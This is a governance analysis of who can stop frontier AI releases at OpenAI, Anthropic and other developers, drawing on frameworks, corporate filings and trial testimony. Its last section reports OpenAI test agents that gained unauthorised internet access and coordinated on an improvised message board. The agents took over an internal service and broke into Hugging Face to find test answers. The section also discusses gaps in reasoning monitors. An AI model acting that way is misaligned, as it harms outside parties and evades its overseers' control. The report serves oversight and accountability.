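| Independent checks from inside | Internal audit | A chief audit executive or similar | Possibly the internal team |
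| Checks from outside | External assurance providers | Outside auditors, where appropriate | External auditor or evaluator |
| Oversight | Governing body | A board committee or other independent body | Independent board committee |

The four layers do not specify who appoints the team's leader or sets its budget, which matters more than the team's name. If the head of research does both, the directors will receive management's opinion of its own controls. If the board committee does both, the company has an internal audit function in Schuett's strict sense, but it may have nobody in the second line to challenge researchers while they are still building a model.

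A company needs both a monitoring team and an assurance team. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have already signed an EU chapter that treats monitoring and assurance as separate jobs, so using the Accord to combine them would be a step backwards.

### Who can stop a release?

None of the four layers gives anyone the explicit power to stop a release. The internal team and the board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems. The committee could argue that this includes holding back a model until it is repaired, and the chief executive could argue equally well that the company can release the model now and repair it later. The full board can overrule the chief executive, but a committee that only receives reports may learn about a launch too late to ask the board for a vote.

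The technical authority proposed for NASA would have been in a stronger position, because some decisions would have needed its consent. Elsewhere in the EU's code, companies promise to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, as it should have been on those who wanted to launch the shuttle the night before the Challenger disaster. However, the company still chooses who decides whether the risks are acceptable.

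OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general let its safety committee halt a release, so a board-level veto is possible in practice. The company's managers can also halt a release without being told to. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing of the accord.

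Any of the six boards could settle the question by adding a sentence to the committee's charter, for instance that the company will not release a model above a certain level of capability until the committee has read the outside evaluator's report. With a major model every 110 days, that would mean three or four extra meetings a year, which directors could probably fit in. Delays to launches would be a bigger problem, especially if a rival's board had set no such condition.

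### Supporters and critics

Zuckerberg presented the Accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept, and wrote that several layers of audits and reviews should give people more confidence in the technology. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was intended to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Another advantage is speed, since Zuckerberg and his allies went from a conversation at a state dinner to six signatures in about a week, and a law would have taken much longer. They may have moved so fast because they asked for little. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had previously promised to.

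Most critics object that companies face no consequences for breaking the agreement, which Trump himself called "morally binding". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted in Nautilus's *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, called it "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety on their own terms. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert, pointed out that it neither defines "alignment" or "robust internal controls" nor provides a way to measure them. This would also be a problem for auditors, who need a standard to compare a company's controls with. Senator Elizabeth Warren calls self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

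A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, makes a more precise criticism in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, when CFIUS makes an agreement with a company to reduce such a risk, the terms must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, which is not legally enforceable.

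The author is right about enforcement but a little too hard on the wording, since the document also says that the companies "are committed to doing this". The December dates have made the promises somewhat easier to verify, because in January anyone can ask Meta whether it has hired an auditor. The auditor's findings will be harder to learn, since none of the four layers requires a company to publish them.

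Some signatories had asked for more. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation of every American frontier developer, with compulsory third-party audits and permanent evaluators inside the companies. According to Nautilus, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." At the White House, Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The Accord says its steps might one day become law.

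A developer can sign a voluntary pledge and ask for a compulsory one without hypocrisy. If it delays a model for an audit, it can lose customers to a developer that does not, so even a careful board has reason to want the same rule for everyone. Microsoft and Amazon have so far made no commitments under the Accord.

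## How do AI companies divide the responsibility?

The White House Accord calls on six companies to set up similar controls, but each already has its own way of deciding whether to release a model. Suppose a developer's new model is much better at hacking than its predecessor. Tests suggest that it has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has promised extra safeguards. Engineers have built the safeguards, the launch is two weeks away, and somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

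OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about who is responsible for technology risk than Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have. OpenAI and Anthropic also have unusual legal structures meant to protect a public mission.

### The assessment at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. For each, a model's capability is "High" if it would significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a Critical model needs them during development.

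Staff begin by running automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They compare the scores with levels they set beforehand and put the results in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of tests as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since people often find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

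The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can first ask for slower checks, such as having human experts try to misuse the model. A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that those safeguards work. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It must try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

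The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. They can also decide without hearing from the group, which under the framework has no ability to "filibuster". The same leaders choose the group's chair, who has the final say over its decisions, and appoint its members for one-year terms, so a member who objects to several launches could be off the group within a year.

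The Safety Advisory Group is therefore much like NASA's advisory safety staff, whose silence did not stop work from going ahead. Its one advantage over them is that OpenAI promises to document its decisions and reasoning. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a chief executive who overrules the group has to expect colleagues to find out.

OpenAI may also relax the standard the group applies if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than its rival. The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the chief executive makes the final decision on this too, and is the person under the most pressure to keep up with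 that rival.

The group depends on the specialists who do the testing. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It matters who these specialists report to, because a tester who works for the head of a product has to tell their own boss when the product isn't ready.

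### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and added a commercial subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time.

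State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions that they obtained in return (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). The group had opposed OpenAI's original plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no control over the company. It considers the outcome much better than that plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

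Under its signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work better than people) benefits all of humanity. If holding back the hacking model for three months would cost $2 billion in sales, the directors would have to disregard that loss. They would still know the figure, though, and most commercial arguments for a quick launch can be restated as benefits to humanity. The rule is most useful to a director who already wants to delay, because colleagues cannot properly reply that shareholders would lose money.

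Another concession gives the Safety and Security Committee, a group outside management, the power to stop a launch. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require further safeguards, "up to and including halting the release", even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. The committee already existed, and OpenAI (2025) had said that February that the committee could delay a release until the company resolved safety concerns. The agreements turned this policy, which OpenAI could have dropped, into a promise to two state governments.

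The extent of the committee's power is less certain. Not For Private Gain describes it as a right of approval, but the language it quotes gives the committee authority to halt. Under a right of approval, the launch waits until the committee agrees, whereas under a power to halt it goes ahead unless the committee acts in time. The documents that would settle this are not public. Not For Private Gain (2026) has since called on OpenAI to publish the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and to explain which decisions count as "safety and security". Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the committee could stop OpenAI from using the hacking model internally before any release.

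The committee can stop only what it knows about. The *Preparedness Framework* gives it "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports, but does not require anyone to send it each Capabilities Report or to notify it when the chief executive overrules the Safety Advisory Group. Automatically notifying the committee when that happens would take almost no effort and would rarely be needed, and the notice would reach the directors when they were most likely to want to step in.

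The terms published in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) give the nonprofit access to the company's models and employees, so a committee member who wants to know more could question the engineer who ran a test. Senior executives must also be available to meet the attorneys general's offices at least quarterly, and OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights. The attorneys general can hire experts to assess such a transaction at OpenAI's expense. These powers suit slow changes in how OpenAI is governed, but an attorney general is unlikely to learn of a disputed launch until after it has happened.

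### Two boards with nearly the same members

The nonprofit has the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. This gives it firm formal control, but in October 2025 all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

A director who sits on both boards has a duty to a charity in one role and to a business with shareholders in the other. On safety questions, the mission-only rule removes most of the legal conflict, because both roles then require the same thing. It does not remove the human difficulty, because someone who supported a launch date as a company director would have to find fault with their own judgement to block it as a director of the nonprofit.

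Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two nonprofit directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who do not serve on the company's board. In September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He had helped develop the method of training models on human feedback while at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. According to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. This arrangement appears to satisfy Delaware's condition, and lets him hear the company's discussions without sharing responsibility for its decisions.

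Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI would not have picked him if it had wanted a quiet committee. He and Kolter also give the committee two members who can follow a technical argument and question the answer, which most boards lack. But the agreement requires only two independent directors, and the others can keep holding both seats.

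Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. At the time of the restructuring, the nonprofit held 26% of the shares and other shareholders held 74%. If every share carries one vote, removing a director whom the nonprofit wanted to keep would have required about 90% of the other shareholders' votes (66.7 ÷ 74). That percentage falls if the nonprofit's stake shrinks.

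The nonprofit has a financial incentive to be less cautious. It will receive additional shares if the value of the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias decisions on releases. The directors would not receive the money themselves, but the nonprofit has announced $25 billion of spending on health and on making society resilient to AI, and a higher share price would give it more to spend on such work.

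A lack of staff may be the committee's larger weakness. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full time to help them oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired people for grant-making and general operations. Such staff may exist without public evidence of them. If they don't, the committee has to rely on analysis by the same people whose launch it might halt.

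Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was among the critics who dismissed the arrangement at the start. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. His claim is now too strong about releases, since Kolter has testified that the committee formally requested delays to two models. It may still be right about everything else, because outside safety and security the nonprofit has little power except to choose and remove directors.

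### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It ranks models in three tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also addresses harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI is still developing a method. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until better safeguards reduce that risk.

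The section on responsibility in OpenAI's framework is less than a page long. OpenAI OpCo, an American subsidiary, is responsible for compliance in California. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk there. The framework refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for the release decision.

Two sets of directors therefore oversee the same model. The Safety and Security Committee can halt its release, while the Irish board has a duty of oversight for Europe but no stated power to halt anything. A parent company normally appoints its subsidiary's directors, often from among its own employees, so the Irish board's independence depends on who its members are. The framework doesn't identify them, or the executives responsible for monitoring and assurance, which the EU code treats as separate jobs.

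The process for changing the framework is similar. The legal department runs it, and the company presents important changes to the committee and to the Irish board "for oversight". The text does not require directors to approve these changes.

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer framework a watered-down version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the older framework, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators when a model warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. Under the newer one, it "may" seek outside input. The older framework also makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards, while the newer one mentions the group mainly as a source of recommendations. These differences matter because California can fine OpenAI for breaking only the newer framework. OpenAI (2026) replies, in effect, that the *Preparedness Framework* remains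 the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Both descriptions are accurate, and any company's lawyers would promise less in the document that carries penalties.

The older framework is outdated. It was written before the restructuring, so it refers to a single OpenAI board and leaves out the committee's power to halt a release by itself. OpenAI also meant to update it before any model reached the Critical level. The company was still rewriting it in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach that level, in cybersecurity.

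### Anthropic's scaling officer and chief executive

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who must make sure that the company carries out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in 2024. OpenAI's documents include no equivalent post.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the release decision begins much as it does at OpenAI. Staff test the model and write one report on its capabilities and another on its safeguards, and colleagues and outside experts comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together. Before releasing the model, they must send their decision, the reports and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026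 and now puts much of its analysis into regular risk reports.

Because the officer's approval is part of the decision, the officer can presumably block a release, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. Kaplan's position as a founder probably helps, since a chief executive would find it awkward to push aside someone so senior. But he also leads scientific work at the company, and the EU's code presumes that the executive who monitors risk should not run research. Anthropic has signed the code and may well have given that monitoring job to someone else, but the person with the clearest power to block a new model is still one of the company's founders.

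Under the 2025 policy, the directors learn of the decision before the launch. That is a firmer promise than the "visibility" OpenAI's framework offers its committee, and with two weeks to go, they would have time to object. But the policy does not give them a vote, so to stop the hacking model's launch they would have to use the ordinary power any board has over a chief executive.

Such an objection would naturally start in the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL on the company's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither comes from AI research, though Narasimhan has relevant experience because a drug company has to prove that a medicine is safe before selling it. The committee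 would need technical help to judge whether a test of hacking ability was any good, and with only two members it has very little time for the work.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders thought that this form did too little by itself. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to anyone on the public's behalf. The trust is meant to add that accountability. Its five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and they have no financial stake in the company.

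The trust holds a special class of shares that pays nothing and has one main use, electing and removing a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit lists the five classes in the filing:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors; generally nothing else |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
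| A | Public investors | One vote per share on general matters |
| E | Other employees | Limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Public investors can therefore own most of the company's value without being able to outvote seven people, and neither group can elect a majority of the board. Investors who wanted the hacking model released sooner or held back would have little leverage over the directors.

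The trust does not approve releases and cannot dismiss the chief executive. If trustees thought a launch was reckless, they would have to remove some of their directors, elect others, and rely on the new majority to stop the launch or replace the chief executive. That could hardly happen in two weeks. The trustees' power over board seats is better suited to dealing with a chief executive who keeps making bad decisions than to stopping a single bad decision. Still, directors have a reason to take a trustee's phone call seriously if they know the trustees can remove them. The trust also advises the board and the company's leaders, as Anthropic noted when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee.

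So far the trust has chosen directors who have experience running large organisations. It appointed Narasimhan, for instance, who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Such directors may be hard to intimidate, but they have other demanding jobs.

The founders' influence extends beyond their own share of the seats. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the committee that nominates directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust can still elect whom it likes to its own seats, but for the other seats an executive helps pick the candidates and the founders' votes decide the election.

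Under the company's plan, the founders' special shares will disappear once most of the founders have gone. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with only about a third of the seats coming up for election each year. A hostile buyer would therefore need longer to take over the board. Many investors dislike staggered terms because they also protect directors who are doing a bad job.

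Whether others can take away the trust's powers matters as much as the powers themselves. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough supermajority of stockholders could at the time change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's lawyers presented this as a failsafe in case the trustees went wrong. If a similar rule applies after the listing and the founders' shares count towards it, nobody could assemble a supermajority without the founders. They could then protect the trust from impatient investors or join those investors in weakening it.

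The legal standard for directors also differs between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. The filing warns investors that this might lead the company to delay or give up opportunities. A director could therefore vote to hold back the hacking model at a cost of $2 billion, or vote to release it for the sake of that money. OpenAI's directors could not count the money as a reason to release it, because they must exclude financial considerations from safety decisions.

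### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release a model. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", staff must write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can release the model generally only after the appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate.

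The weakness is that these bodies consist of Google's own managers. The framework's February 2025 version named three candidates, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, but did not specify which of them decides in a given case or who may overrule it. It gave the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, no part in the decision.

Alphabet's board has a newer committee that could take up AI safety. In 2025 the company settled a suit by shareholders who blamed its directors for exposing it to antitrust penalties. It agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a board committee on risk and compliance, which had been the audit committee's work. A committee of senior vice-presidents would report to the chief executive on the same subject. The settlement concerned competition law, so it does not require the new board committee to review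 safety cases. But breaching SB 53 or the EU's AI Act would be a compliance failure, so the committee would find it hard to justify never asking about those laws.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, the company will not release a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold until safeguards reduce the risk, and will stop developing one that reaches "critical" if it cannot reduce the risk. Researchers inside and outside the company contribute to the assessment, and senior-level decision-makers review it, but the framework does not give their titles. It also gives directors no role in approving a release. As chief executive and controlling shareholder, Zuckerberg could overrule any of these decision-makers.

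Microsoft's framework, from the same month, is more exact about the last step. Staff send their test results and a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, and must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Those officers, or their delegates, make the final decision. The process is subject to internal audit and board oversight, so Microsoft has a third line, at least in principle. It has not published when directors would hear about a particular model. Allowing delegates is sensible for routine cases, but it makes it harder to know who approved a model at a threshold.

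xAI, which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired in February 2026, has published the least about people. Its 2025 risk management framework assigns "risk owners" to reduce the dangers it identifies, which gives each danger a named person somewhere in the company. It does not set out who recommends a release, who decides, or what happens if a risk owner objects. Nor does it give any role to outside directors. Musk runs the combined company, so the practical answer to most of these questions is probably Musk.

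### Advice, vetoes and staff

| Company | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides | Who else can block a release | What the board is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing staff; Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee; the board | Whatever the committee asks for; no fixed trigger |
| Anthropic | Testing staff, with comments from colleagues and outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board, through its general powers; the trust only by replacing directors | The decision and reports, before the launch |
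| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | An internal governance body | Nobody named | Not specified |
| Meta | Researchers inside and outside the company | Senior decision-makers, without titles | Nobody named | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Testing staff | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Nobody named; general board oversight | Not specified for individual models |
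| xAI | Risk owners | Not specified | Nobody named | Not specified |

OpenAI's committee is the only body outside management with explicit power to stop a particular launch. Google DeepMind has the better default, because it does not release a model until its safety case has been approved. No company has published a rule that combines the two by requiring people who do not work for the chief executive to approve each launch. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's committee already has this right of approval, and OpenAI could confirm it by releasing one document.

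More independent overseers tend to know less about what they oversee. Anthropic's trustees have no money at stake and nobody in the company can fire them for an unwelcome opinion, but they are two steps away from the release decision. Its Responsible Scaling Officer takes part in every release decision but is less independent, being also a founder. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees all the evidence, but the executives it advises can remove its members. Kolter and Christiano come closest to combining independence with knowledge, since they understand the technology, can question the company's engineers and have no vote on its board.

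Board members still work only part-time, and none of these frameworks guarantees them their own technical staff, who could rerun a test on the hacking model or check whether a safeguard withstands a new kind of attack. OpenAI's nonprofit could afford such a staff. Ten researchers at $1 million a year each would cost 0.04% of the $25 billion it has committed to its other work. They would need access to the company's models and computers, and the Delaware terms already give the nonprofit a claim to the models.

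## How have these arrangements worked when tested?

Most of the public evidence on how an AI developer's board behaves under pressure comes from OpenAI. In 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs the rival developer xAI, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had abandoned the company's charitable mission. Former directors and executives testified under oath at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Two months later OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during a test, and OpenAI published an account, with dates, of what its staff had noticed beforehand.

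The jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk plans to appeal. The case was about the charity's mission and money, so the verdict does not settle whether directors had received honest information.

### What directors heard before November 2023

In 2023 a six-person nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, had believed that this structure could resist pressure from investors, according to her testimony as reported by Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. The structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, but McCauley said directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

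Helen Toner, another director, learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She was not surprised, and told the court, "I was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, The Verge, 2026). Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). As at Blue Bell, management was left to decide what the board needed to know, although Altman may have thought a chatbot built on an existing model was too minor to report.

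Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, described a more serious problem involving the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that was supposed to review new models before release. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared one model to skip the review. Asked under oath whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

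Several of these witnesses had reasons to be hostile. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. McCauley and Toner lost their board seats in the dispute that followed. Murati now runs a competing company, but wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, which makes the testimony about the skipped review harder to dismiss.

### The release in India

According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, former OpenAI safety employee Rosie Campbell told the jury that Microsoft made GPT-4 available in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the model. Campbell did not think this model was very dangerous, but was concerned that OpenAI needed reliable habits before its models became more powerful.

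*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous summary of a New Yorker investigation, also says Microsoft released a product in India without the required review, but describes the product as an early version of ChatGPT. It adds that Altman did not tell the board.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a different accusation, that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. This is probably a separate event, since it concerns a later model and a decision by Altman, not Microsoft. Molo put the accusation to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He is right, because without a review nobody can know that a model is safe until after its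 release.

Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but called this a "speculative opinion". OpenAI has also argued that Musk sued mainly to damage a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." These responses do not address Campbell's account of the order of events in India.

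Nobody has shown that the release harmed anyone, but it showed that OpenAI's panel could not make Microsoft, which had its own copy of the model, wait for a review. If the New Yorker account is right, the directors could not have raised this with Microsoft because they did not know about it.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

By autumn 2023 specialists were raising concerns directly with the board. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had sent other directors memos about Altman's conduct. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Lawyers had advised it to say little. Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any single act, had led to the dismissal. Such a pattern would have been hard to explain in a short statement.

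The directors had used their strongest power, and it failed within days. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could not get a clear explanation of their reasons from them, according to California Insider. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year. By 18 November its lawyers were preparing papers for a new company, and Nadella offered jobs to Altman and any employees who left. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Altman was back a few days later, according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) report on Nadella's testimony.

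McCauley and another independent director resigned. Campbell worried that their replacements did not have "the same kind of safety experience".

The board could legally dismiss Altman but could not keep the company together afterwards. Employees could leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire all of them. A documented account of the skipped review might have persuaded some employees to stay, and perhaps Murati, who already knew about it. But it might also have exposed the people who had complained, and it would not have changed Microsoft's interest in keeping OpenAI's staff and leaders together.

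The OpenAI episode is a warning for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose main power, like that of OpenAI's board, is to replace people. Employees are much less likely to threaten to resign over a month's delay to a launch than over the dismissal of a chief executive. The episode cannot show whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, or whether OpenAI would have been safer under someone else.

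### Two requests for delay

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and it is also meant to be able to take smaller steps. It had four members in November 2025. That month its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee's work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not only existential dangers.

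Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported the statement from the courtroom, and Not For Private Gain quotes more of it from the transcript. Kolter said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

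This is the best evidence that a board committee at an AI developer has affected what the company releases. It also suggests that directors now hear about models before the public does, since the committee could not have asked for more data before a final review without knowing that a launch was planned. Kolter was describing his own committee's record, but he was under oath and in front of lawyers who had every reason to look for a contradiction.

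OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. The requests may predate the October 2025 agreements that strengthened the committee's position, because Kolter had already chaired it for more than a year by then. Without the dates and reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a delay led to better safeguards or only to a later launch. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble.

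Kolter also testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. They all work for the company that the committee oversees. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, indicated under questioning by Musk's lawyers that the nonprofit had no safety research staff of its own, and called it a "grantmaking organization". One of the safety teams Kolter listed was the preparedness team. OpenAI has denied reports that this team was dissolved. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, says that other groups took over its duties. If so, the committee would have to find out which group now does the tests it relies on.

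### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Not For Private Gain puts the number of agents in the attack at about 700.

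Staff at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did | Who is known to have heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had internet access they were not allowed | Did not make the message board known to those who later led the response | One internal team |
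| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board and the hacking test | Advised that the test did not need to stop | On-call staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Shut it down and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July | Leaders of incident response, who did not know that the message board existed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected | Not stated |
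| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were involved | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | Executives, through regular reports |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models had caused the break-in | Told the public | The Safety and Security Committee, by then receiving briefings |

The on-call staff have a reasonable defence for 27 June, because they had traced the suspicious activity to a test that instructs models to hack and should have expected such activity. But the test was supposed to run in a closed environment, and agents were using a message board that nobody had given them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the 27 June alert as a main finding of OpenAI's report.

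The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI resumed the same kind of test two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its own systems. The leaders who handled the incident did not know that the message board existed, although one team had seen it in use in May and responders had identified it in June. Some people at OpenAI had therefore known about the board for about six weeks, much as some people at TSB knew about the limited testing.

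OpenAI also had a tool that might have caught the agents in time. It monitors the reasoning that models write down as they work. Before the incident, OpenAI used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. Still, a director with no knowledge of hacking could have asked which activities the monitors did not cover and understood why the answer mattered.

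Not For Private Gain considers the incident "foreseeable and avoidable". The group campaigns for stronger control by the nonprofit and has an interest in finding failures, but it takes its dates largely from OpenAI's own reports. OpenAI partly concedes the point. Its blog post of 26 August says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report published the same day says "could have".

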